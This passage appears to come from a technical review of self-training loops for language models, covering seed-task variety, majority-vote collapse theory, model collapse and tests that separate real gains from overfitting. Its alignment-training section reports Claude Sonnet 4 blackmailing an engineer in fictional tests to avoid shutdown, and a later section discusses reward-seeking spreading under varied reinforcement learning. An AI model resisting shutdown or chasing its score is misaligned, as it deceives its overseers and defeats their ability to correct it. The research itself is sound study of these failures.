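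## Do more numerous and more varied seed tasks prevent overfitting?

A self-training loop strengthens a habit only if answers that show it tend to score better on the loop's own tasks. A larger and broader set of tasks should therefore make it harder for narrow habits to spread. But "larger and broader" combines three properties that can vary independently.

- **Number** is how many different seed tasks the loop uses.
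- **Variety** is how much the tasks differ in what they require. Ten thousand long-division problems are numerous but not varied.
- **Difficulty** depends on the model as well as the task. One measure is the share of the model's answers that are wrong before training.

An experiment that adds problems drawn at random from the same collection mainly tests the effect of having more problems, because the mix of problem types and the average difficulty stay about the same.

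### The case for more tasks

A model is less able to memorise its seed tasks when there are more of them. In the error bound that Huang and colleagues proved for best-of-N training, the term that includes memorisation is inversely proportional to the number of seed tasks. The bound assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the seed tasks, so it gives no guarantee on geometry for a model trained on algebra problems, however many there are.

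Varied tasks are supposed to discourage shortcuts. For example, say that always answering with a small whole number raises the score by 0.5 on one kind of task and lowers it by 0.05 on every other kind. If training uses only the first kind, it strengthens the shortcut. With five equally common kinds, the shortcut raises the average score by only 0.06. With eleven it has no effect on the average, and with twenty it lowers the average slightly, so training weakens the shortcut.

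This argument depends on the model applying the shortcut to every task or to none. A large model can usually distinguish a counting problem from an essay, so it may learn to use the shortcut only on tasks where it raises the score.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Self-Instruct, published in 2022, was an early attempt to build variety into self-generated data. It started with 175 tasks written by people and showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time as examples for writing new ones. It kept a new task only if its overlap with every earlier task was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Training on the resulting 52,000 or so instructions made GPT-3 much better at following unfamiliar ones, with most of the gain coming from about the first 16,000.

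The filter removes near-copies by comparing wording, so it would keep both "Sort these names alphabetically" and "Arrange the following surnames from A to Z", even though they require the same skill. It also doesn't check the answers. When the researchers inspected a sample, only about half of the examples were valid in every part.

Later loops often start with far more tasks. *Self-Verified Distillation* took 53,125 questions in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in programming from an existing collection and ignored the answers that came with them. Even the programming set was about 50 times the size of Self-Instruct's starting list, but training on unfiltered answers still caused the harm described earlier.

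### Varied situations in alignment training

A clean test of variety holds the number of examples fixed and changes only how much they differ. Some of the best recent evidence of this kind comes from alignment training. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training data meant to prevent this. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions over three such tests.

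| Training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first added set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in situations very similar to the tests, and it barely helped. In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This is much less like the tests, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling them. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the tests reduces misbehaviour on the tests without much improving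 behaviour elsewhere. This is close to memorising a type of situation instead of individual tasks.

They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the differences. Variety doesn't fully explain them either. To produce the advice set, Claude revised each prompt and later rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how it should behave. Skipping the prompt revision raised the rate of harmful actions only to 2%, but skipping the response rewrite raised it to 19%.

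Another of their results is closer to a test of variety alone, because the number of user requests stayed the same. They added descriptions of software tools to existing reinforcement learning tasks and varied the general instructions, but left the requests unchanged. The requests didn't need the tools, yet this training substantially reduced harmful actions in the tests.

Claude wrote and revised much of the data, but the constitution supplied a human standard for a good response, so the work doesn't test a purely self-scored loop.

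The planning experiments by Gurung and colleagues showed that varied answers can help too, but they used the same problems throughout, so they did not test the effect of varied tasks.

### More problems made majority voting less stable

When He and colleagues increased the number of problems in a self-scored loop, they found the opposite of what we would expect if more tasks prevented overfitting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so each problem was repeated more often in runs with smaller subsets.

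| Problems | Average visits per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Over-optimisation |
| 2,048 | 9 | Over-optimisation |
| 8,192 | 2 | Over-optimisation |
| 16,384 | 1 | Over-optimisation |

Each of the three smallest problem sets had three runs with different random seeds. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, but all of those with 512 did. With 32 problems, the model soon gave the same answer to a given problem in nearly every sample, while its true accuracy on those problems stayed high.

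The failure with 512 or more problems is over-optimisation. Memorisation can't explain it, because memorisation would be worst with 32 problems, when the model saw each one 600 times.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems causes only local changes, because the model can fit 32 problems without changing how it handles others. As evidence, they report that after 600 updates the model's divergence from the original was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a larger divergence could be a result of collapse rather than its cause, since Shafayat and colleagues saw the divergence jump at the moment of collapse.

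A second experiment is harder to interpret. He and colleagues made one pass through each of four mathematics collections, which had roughly 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 problems. The runs on the two largest collections clearly over-optimised, while the runs on the two smallest were still improving or holding steady when they ended. But one pass through 56,000 problems takes seven times as many updates as one through 8,000, so training length could explain the difference. The 600-update experiment does not have this problem.

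### A race between separate answers and a shared bias

Ding explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified model in which each of N problems has two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model answers plus, and $p = \sigma(z)$ the corresponding probability. The model draws three samples per problem (K = 3), and training rewards those that match the majority. On average, each visit to a problem moves its $z$ in proportion to

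$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when plus is the more common answer and negative when minus is, so on every problem the model drifts towards the answer it already gives more often. The drift is weak when that answer's probability is near 50%, because the vote could go either way, and when it is near 100%, because there is little left to change. It is strongest at $z = 1.317$, where the more common answer has a probability of 79%.

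The problems also share some of the model's weights. Ding represents this by splitting each problem's log-odds into two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Each problem $i$ has its own parameter $u_i$, and all the problems share a parameter $v$, which could represent a preferred answer or format. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each problem. The result of training then depends on whether the $u_i$ or $v$ changes faster.

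1. **Separate sharpening slows down as N grows.** With more problems, each one comes up less often. Per update, its own parameter moves at an average rate of $(\eta/N)F(z_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. **The shared parameter learns from every problem.** It moves all the log-odds at a rate of $\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$, where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. This rate doesn't depend on N.
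3. **At the start, the pushes cancel.** If half of the problems favour plus and half favour minus, all with the same confidence $a$ (the size of $z$), then $\langle F\rangle = 0$.
4. **Chance upsets the balance.** Suppose that random sampling shifts every log-odds by a small amount $w$ towards plus. The plus problems become slightly more confident and the minus problems slightly less. Below 79%, greater confidence means a stronger push, so the average push becomes $\langle F\rangle \approx F'(a)\,w$, and the shift grows.
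5. **Sharpening eventually stops the growth.** Above 79%, greater confidence means a weaker push. The minus problems then push harder than the plus problems, and the shift shrinks. The time needed to reach 79% is proportional to N, so a larger set gives the shift more time to grow.

Dividing the growth rate of the shift by the rate of sharpening removes time from the calculation. By the time the problems reach 79%, the shift has grown by a factor of

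$$e^{\lambda^2 N G}, \qquad G = \ln\frac{F(1.317)}{F(a)}$$

In Ding's simulations, collapse became more likely than not once the exponent reached about 2.6, which corresponds to roughly 13-fold growth. The threshold is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

For $a = 0.5$, the favoured answer starts at 62% probability. The push at that probability is 0.0576 and its maximum is 0.0962, so $G = \ln(0.0962/0.0576) \approx 0.51$.

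| Initial confidence $a$ | Share of the favoured answer | G | Threshold at λ = 0.1 | Threshold at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.51 | about 500 | about 130 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | about 4,500 | about 1,100 |
| 1.32 or more | 79% or more | 0 | none | none |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, a chance shift grows less than twofold with 128 problems but about 14-fold with 512. Past the threshold, the model converges on the same answer for every problem. In the simulations, 80% of the initial majority answers were right, but the self-score then rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%.

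For $a = 0.5$, the simulated thresholds were 536 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 100 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Some of the agreement with the formula is expected, because its constant, 2.6, comes from the same simulations. But that one constant was fitted across seven couplings and a range of confidence levels, with thresholds from 60 to 8,740, which is better evidence that the formula describes the simplified model correctly.

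The choice of $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives a threshold near 500, is arbitrary, and Ding didn't measure the coupling in any language model. The threshold's similarity to the result of He and colleagues, whose runs failed somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, is therefore no evidence for the theory. The threshold also depends on the training method. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it was about 900 with Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, which is nine times the threshold with plain gradient descent.

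### Difficulty and confidence

In this theory, difficulty matters only through the model's confidence. Ding simulated a mixture of problems in which the model was nearly undecided on 30% ($a = 0.3$) and gave one answer a probability of 88% on the other 70%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold was about 14,700 problems, whereas the formula gives about 270 if all the problems start at $a = 0.3$. In another mixture, where the model was confident on most problems, no run collapsed even with 24,000 problems.

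Adding tasks can therefore make a loop more stable if the model already answers most of them consistently. This fits the finding by Shafayat and colleagues that training on the problems where the model's answers initially agreed most delayed collapse. Consistent answers can still be wrong.

He and colleagues found that base language models with less certain outputs collapsed sooner, as the theory predicts. But in their majority-vote runs, a sampling temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse, even though a higher temperature makes answers less certain. This needn't contradict the theory, because temperature also changes the size of the updates and the number of errors in long solutions, and the two-answer model doesn't fully represent either effect.

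### When learning one problem helps with others

So far, the problems share only a bias. In a real network they can also share a method, so that becoming more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others. Ding calls this a protective coupling because it moves all the problems out of the unstable range sooner.

Let $k_u$ be the strength of the shared bias, $k_s$ the strength of the protective coupling and $k_d$ the effect of training on a problem that is specific to that problem. The exponent becomes

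$$G\,\frac{N k_u}{k_d + N k_s}$$

It grows in proportion to N without protection, but protection limits it to at most $G k_u/k_s$. If that limit is below about 2.6, no number of problems should cause collapse.

In the simulations, Ding used a parameter $\mu$ with $k_s = \mu^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the formula predicts that $\mu = 0.03$ nearly doubles the threshold, to about 950, and that protection is complete above $\mu = 0.044$. At $\mu = 0.04$, only 44% of runs with 32,768 problems collapsed, and at 0.05 or more none did.

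A more varied set of problems might be less stable under majority voting than an equally large set of closely related ones, though the paper doesn't test this. Closely related problems have a method in common, so the protective coupling between them may be strong. Unrelated problems have less method in common but can still require the same answer format, so they could still share a bias.

Varied seed tasks also protect only against the model giving one answer to everything. A model that applies the same wrong method to every problem would avoid that failure but still become more certain of its wrong answers.

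### Tests in a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. Ding then trained it on its own majority votes.

One version used the network's output directly, which allowed a strong shared bias towards one answer. A second version ran the network twice, once with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any constant bias towards plus or minus.

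The version without a shared bias did not collapse in any of 168 runs, which used up to 2,048 problems. Ding then added an adjustable bias to the same network, and it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs at the two strongest settings. This is good evidence that the shared bias caused the collapse, because the task, the self-score and the range of problem counts were the same.

The ordinary version behaved much like the language models in He et al. In one setting, none of its six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42 runs.

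Predicting individual outcomes from the untrained state was much harder. Ding measured the couplings before self-training, put them into the simplified model and predicted the chance of collapse for 154 combinations of network and number of problems. The predictions were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, slightly worse than always predicting collapse, which would have been right in 73%. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. One network had a calculated G of zero, which should have prevented collapse with any number of problems, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

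The predictions ranked the runs well. A randomly chosen collapsed run had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen stable run about 87% of the time. Much of this success came from separating networks with a shared bias from those without one, which is easier than finding a threshold for a particular network.

One cause of the errors is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the problems, while the shared bias only halved. But the ordinary networks changed much less, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation.

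A bias can also affect many problems without giving them all the same answer. Ding added a reward for answering plus and minus equally often, which, when strong enough, prevented collapse to a single answer in all 24 runs. Accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums.

### Stability on a few tasks

A model in a self-training loop can train on 32 problems without collapsing and still learn nothing useful from them. Once all its samples for each problem agree, the run is stable largely because training has almost stopped.

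Gains from training on a small set may also be limited to the tasks in that set. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers. Before training, the model's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. After training, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time on average. The model had no answer key to memorise, but it was tested on the same 30 problems it was trained on, so the gain could be specific to them.

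This distinction may not matter to someone who only needs answers to those 30 problems. Researchers call this use *test-time training*, because the model adapts to the questions it has to answer. In a separate run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 40 problems from another competition, AMC 2023. The model improved on those problems and also on the AIME, which it hadn't trained on.

Training on small sets transfers somewhat, but it may only bring out abilities the model already had, as probably happened in the earlier experiment with 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong. If so, a few dozen tasks may be enough, and adding thousands more mostly gives a shared bias more time to grow.

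### What variety can't penalise

The case for variety is compatible with the collapse on large sets because they concern different kinds of habit. One is the small-number shortcut, and the other is a bias, such as a more confident tone, that raises the self-score by, say, 0.05 on every kind of task.

| Equally common kinds of task | Average effect of the shortcut | Average effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
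| 1 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 11 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| 20 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

With one kind of task, the shortcut has ten times the effect of the bias. With twenty kinds, training strengthens only the bias, so variety prevents the model from learning the shortcut but doesn't reduce the bias. Longer answers had a similar advantage in the loops that used judge prompts, as did repeating a single answer under majority voting.

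Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will score well and does that.

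*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes. A likely reason is that the training signal is divided as in Ding's theory. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only when that environment comes up, while a strategy that works everywhere is reinforced by every update.

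Neither work tests a loop where the model alone judges its outputs, and a toy model can't show how common reward-seeking is in practice. But the risk seems at least as large in a self-scored loop, because the model that writes the answers also contains the judge's preferences, and "write what I would rate highly" works on every task.

The same reasoning helps explain the more encouraging results from Kutasov and colleagues. Training on varied situations teaches the model whatever the good examples have in common. In their advice set, that was careful ethical reasoning, because a written standard had shaped every response. In a purely self-scored loop, the selected answers share whatever the self-score rewards, which may not be quality.

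### When the model writes its own tasks

Some loops have a model write a steady supply of new tasks. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another copy solves them, and the majority answer to each problem serves as its label. The task-writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's samples agree with the majority answer, and it loses reward for writing problems that resemble each other. He et al. list other rules for rewarding the task-writer, including one based on how much the solver's performance changes.

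If $\hat p$ is the share of samples that agree with the majority, R-Zero's reward for difficulty is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The task-writer earns no reward for a problem on which the solver always gives the same answer, and half the maximum for one with 75% agreement. As the solver becomes more consistent, the task-writer has to find harder problems to keep earning the reward, and the majority vote is less reliable on harder problems. In the R-Zero experiments, the share of correct labels, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, even though the tasks were new in every round.

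A question can also split the answers 50/50 because it is ambiguous or missing information, rather than because it is suitably difficult. Such questions can earn the task-writer a high reward, but they have no correct answer for the solver to learn.

The reward for uncertainty encourages some variety over time. Once the solver has become consistent on one topic, the task-writer gets no reward for problems about it, and training pushes it towards other topics. But the solver can become consistently wrong. Its answers then agree just as often as if it had mastered the topic, so the task-writer moves on before the error is corrected. The penalty for similar problems doesn't prevent this. Like Self-Instruct's filter, it compares wording, so it can count two problems that need the same method as different.

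According to Ding's theory, the preference for uncertain problems should also make training less stable. In the two-answer model, problems with close to 50% agreement amplify a shared bias most, while problems the solver answers confidently suppress it. A task-writer that replaces every problem once the solver becomes confident would keep the loop in the unstable range. Nobody has shown that R-Zero fails for this reason, and its problems can have many possible answers, but the theory gives no reason to expect endless new tasks to make such a loop safe.

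*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids the decline in label quality by getning its labels from a Python interpreter. The model writes short programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output, and the interpreter runs the program to find the correct answer. The prompt includes some of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Wrong labels can't accumulate as they do with majority voting, because the interpreter's answer doesn't depend on how often the model's answers agree. The tasks can still become less varied, and the interpreter can only check tasks that can be written as programs.

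## Which tests and safeguards distinguish real gains from overfitting?

Even when its training labels are correct, such as those from an interpreter, a model can still memorise its tasks or produce less varied outputs. Each kind of overfitting needs its own test, because a training loop can pass one and fail another.

### Memorisation: new problems and new subjects

Evaluators can test for memorisation by comparing accuracy on the seed tasks, on new tasks of the same kind, and on tasks from other subjects. A gain on the seed tasks alone is memorisation. A gain that extends to new tasks of the same kind, but not to other subjects, is a real but specific skill. If accuracy falls in other subjects, training has damaged the model's abilities there.

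The third comparison is often disappointing. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles and raised its score on new logic puzzles by almost ten points. When they trained it on 20,000 mathematics and science prompts instead, it gained 1.6 points on competition mathematics, 2.9 on word problems with tables and 2.2 on the puzzles, but lost 0.2 on school mathematics.

The test problems must be new, which is hard to guarantee because mathematics collections share many problems. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, converted every problem to a numerical vector representing its meaning and dropped test problems too similar to any training problem. *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, which trained models to write small computer games, went further and kept out of training four families of games, such as horror and rhythm games.

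### Over-optimisation: a second judge in every round

Let $s_t$ be the average self-score after round $t$ and $q_t$ the average score from an independent judge on the same scale. The number to follow is

$$(s_t - s_0) - (q_t - q_0)$$

Subtracting the starting values removes any constant generosity in either judge. If the result keeps growing, the self-score is rising faster than quality.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Semantic Voting* how badly self-training can go without checks. They trained six small models to translate and summarise, using either a judge prompt or low entropy as the self-score, and graded the results with measures not used in training. BLEU, like ROUGE-L, measures overlap in wording, here with a human reference. BLEURT is a trained model that compares meanings. The table shows their results for Llama 8B.

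| | German translation (BLEU) | News summaries (ROUGE-L / BLEURT) | Medical summaries (ROUGE-L / BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.2 | 20.7 / 45.5 | 29.5 / 53.7 |
| Judge prompt | 20.8 | 0.1 / 1.7 | 10.3 / 21.1 |
| Low entropy | 0.0 | 23.2 / 44.8 | 33.9 / 51.6 |

The judge prompt slightly improved the German translations but made the summaries much worse. Low entropy made the translations worse, and its results on summaries were mixed. Of the two independent measures, word overlap rose while similarity in meaning fell, so relying on word overlap alone could have made a small loss look like a gain.

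An independent judge can also be easy to fool. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, replacing a game's plain coloured blocks with real artwork raised a GPT-5.5 judge's art score to 1.8 times its earlier value. The game's code did not change, and randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as suitable ones. A useful check before relying on a judge is to change something irrelevant to quality and see whether the score moves.

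### Narrowing: many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k at large k is the best test for narrowing where answers are checkable. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem. With 5 correct answers among 100 samples, for example, pass@10 is about 42%.

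On Strozzi's easier string-editing tasks, the self-trained model solved 53% within 8 attempts, compared with 46% for the original model. Within 64 attempts, it solved 61.5%, compared with 68% for the original. The extra attempts added 22 points for the original model but only 8.5 for the trained one. Over the same rounds, the number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.8 to 4.1. Varied training data therefore does not guarantee varied outputs, so a test for variety has to use the model's own samples.

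For essays and other text without an answer key, the usual substitutes for checking answers count repeated words. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how much samples overlap in short word sequences, so a higher value means less variety. These counts can't distinguish variety from nonsense, and they didn't detect the incoherence in three of Liu and Han's models. Two other measures did: how improbable the text was under a separate language model, and how far the text's average meaning had moved.

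Low variety can also be an artefact of a shared random seed, as it was in Liu and Han's own runs. They found signs of the same fault in the published data of a peer-reviewed study that used a 27B model.

### Two controls

The first control is the original model at its best decoding settings. If a different temperature or truncation rule gives the same improvement, the training has only saved some effort at test time. In simple self-distillation, tuning the decoding recovered little of the coding gain, but the hyperfitting results below show that this isn't always so. The original and trained models need equally careful tuning, on problems outside the final test.

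The second control is a model trained on answers with the right format but the wrong content, so that it can learn only the format. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports a similar experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own programs that were valid Python but failed at least one test. Accuracy on new problems stayed at about 20%, and the share solved within eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. Training on the same number of fully correct programs raised accuracy by 5.2 points, so format explains practically none of that gain. However, the model had probably already learned the format from earlier training on 300 human solutions, so a base model could gain much more from format alone.

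Both controls need repeated runs. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) repeated training with 16 random seeds and otherwise identical settings, and average mathematics scores differed by up to a factor of two.

### Reading the results together

The numbers in this table are invented. A model trains in a loop on mathematics problems and scores its written solutions on a ten-point scale, using a judge prompt. People rate the same solutions on that scale without knowing which round they come from. Pass@1 and pass@64 are measured on 200 new problems with an answer key.

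| Round | Self-score | Independent score | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 40% | 82% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 46% | 82% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 49% | 79% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 51% | 74% |
| 4 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 52% | 68% |

The independent score stops rising after round 1, and by round 4 the self-score has gained 3.7 points more than the independent one, which is over-optimisation. Someone who saw only the self-score and pass@1 would miss this and keep training. Pass@1 can rise during over-optimisation because the answer key checks only the final number, while the raters read the whole solution. The model may be getting more answers right while padding its reasoning with text that its own judge scores highly.

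The fall in pass@64 is narrowing. By round 4, 28 fewer of the 200 problems are within reach of 64 attempts.

The round 1 model is the one to keep if the controls support it. If the format-only model also scores 45%, five of the six points gained in round 1 don't reflect better mathematics. The rise from 51% to 52% is too small to be meaningful by itself, because one attempt at each of 200 problems gives a standard error of about 3.5 points.

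The table doesn't cover other subjects, so the gain may be specific to this kind of problem, and the model still needs testing on other subjects. Picking the best of several rounds favours those that scored well by luck, so the chosen model also needs a final test on problems that weren't used to choose it.

### Low training loss can mislead

A model can write better after fine-tuning even when its near-zero training loss suggests overfitting. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on only 2,000 short passages, 20 times over, until they predicted the passages almost perfectly. The models became much worse at predicting other text, but their writing improved. The percentages below show how often raters found a model's continuation at least as good as the human author's.

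| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity on new text | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy decoding | 36 | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Original, random sampling | 36 | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Hyperfitted, greedy decoding | 389 | 50.1% | 42.9% |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The hyperfitted model rarely recited its training passages, and blocking any long quotation from them lowered its result on longer texts only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

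The middle row is the decoding control. Hyperfitting beats greedy decoding by 17.3 points on longer texts, but ordinary sampling from the original model already provides 12.9 of those points, and it provides the entire gain on short texts.

*Beyond Temperature* (2026) lowered the original model's temperature until its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. The original still repeated itself, with distinct tokens making up 40% of its text against 68% for the hyperfitted model. Training must therefore have changed which tokens ranked highest, as well as sharpening the distribution.

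Carlsson and colleagues trained a model on passages from outside the model. Its training loss approached zero and its writing improved. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own text. Its training loss also approached zero, but the model had collapsed into repeating a few tokens, which are easy to predict. A low training loss therefore can't replace tests of the output.

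### Keeping human data

Some safeguards need few extra resources. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped planted traits from growing in preference training, and a short trial run to find the step at which collapse occurs can show whether a model is a poor candidate. Neither safeguard corrects a judge that scores wrong answers above right ones. The safeguards that need more resources add information from outside the loop, either human data or a better check on the outputs.

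The case for human data comes from research on *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which the output of each generation of models contaminates the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses rare kinds of text. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has very little variety. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. The earlier result that training on unselected samples changes nothing assumes that none of these problems is present.

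One language experiment repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on text generated by the previous generation of the model. With no original data, performance on real text clearly worsened. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The experiment generated text with beam search, so part of the narrowing in the outputs probably came from the decoding method.

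In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding new synthetic data to the old data with replacing the old data. They trained small language models on simple stories and sampled from them at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The error on real stories rose from generation to generation in every setting when the old data was replaced, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. It stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

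A linear model shows why error stays bounded when data accumulate but not when each generation's data replace the last. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of new squared error. With accumulation, generation $i$ supplies only about $1/i$ of the data, so it adds about $1/i^2$ of that amount, and the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. A bigger dataset alone isn't enough, because if each generation trains on equally large but purely synthetic data, it adds about $1/i$, and that sum grows without limit.

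| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's. Accumulating data limits the error but does not prevent all loss of detail. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment, faces generated by models trained on accumulated data kept major features but still lost details such as glasses.

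Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image study, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most dramatic predictions depend on discarding all earlier data, which developers have no reason to do, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

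The theory since then mostly agrees that keeping real data limits the damage, and it disagrees on how much is necessary.

- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can work even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside the usual assumptions, in which collapse is arbitrarily fast.
- *Model non-collapse* (2025) finds that a constant share of real samples is enough when the task is to estimate the frequencies of a fixed set of items.
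- *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) both derive thresholds for the amount or weight of real data.
- *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that accumulation can't help if an earlier filtering step has already removed something important.

The last warning matters for self-training loops because they filter by design. Suppose that in the earlier example with lists and prose, the judge picks lists 60% of the time, and a share $h$ of each round's training data consists of human answers, 20% of which are lists. The share of lists then changes according to

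$$p' = 0.2h + (1-h)\left[p + 0.2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

Human data limits the effect of the judge's bias but doesn't remove it. Lists settle at about 62% with 10% human answers, 39% with 20% and 24% with 50%, instead of taking over completely.

This safeguard mainly counters narrowing and only partly reduces over-optimisation. It does little to prevent memorisation, especially when there are few human examples. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports that adding 67 exact copies of human-written games to the training set lowered the share of new games that launched without errors from 8.8% to 5.6%. The safeguard also requires human work and more computing. If each round restarts training on all the data accumulated so far, ten rounds process 55 rounds' worth of data instead of ten.

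### More precise checks

A filter can accept wrong answers, which lowers its *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are right), or reject right ones, which lowers its *recall* (the share of right answers that it accepts). *The Verifier is the Curriculum* measured the harm from each kind of mistake. Each time, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own programs for the same set of problems, and varied only the share that passed every test.

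| Correct programs in the training set | Gain on new problems | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points | – |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

With half the precision, the gain was half as large. Rejecting correct answers had almost no effect. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed the result by 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the training set, whereas replacing a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered the result by 1.6 points.

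This gives a rough way to estimate how useful a self-score is. The stricter judge in the earlier table had a precision of 90% on medium-difficulty problems but only 32% on hard ones. If the same proportion held, it would provide nine tenths of the possible gain on medium problems and a third on hard ones. A self-judge could do worse, because its mistakes tend to share a cause, which training may reinforce.

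More samples don't make up for a weak filter. Drawing 32 candidates per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when the filter required every test to pass. When the filter accepted programs passing only half the tests, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

These results apply to fine-tuning on accepted answers. In reinforcement learning, rejecting a right answer trains the model away from it. When the researchers hid a quarter of the correct verdicts in such a run, 61% of the model's own answers were right by the end, compared with 70% with accurate verdicts.

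A strict filter needs many more samples to produce the same amount of training data. In the game experiment, the strict check accepted 73 of 888 programs, while a lenient one accepted 887. The strict check was still worthwhile, because three rounds with it raised the share of clean launches on unfamiliar kinds of game from 8.8% to 42.2%. One round with the lenient check brought no improvement.

Replacing the self-score with an accurate outside check removes the usual form of over-optimisation, though a model can still exploit whatever the check fails to cover. Training can also still lead to memorisation, as in Singh and colleagues' loops, or narrowing, as in Strozzi's. However, the game-writing model solved more of the unfamiliar tasks within 32 attempts than before.

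### Checking the steps as well as the answer

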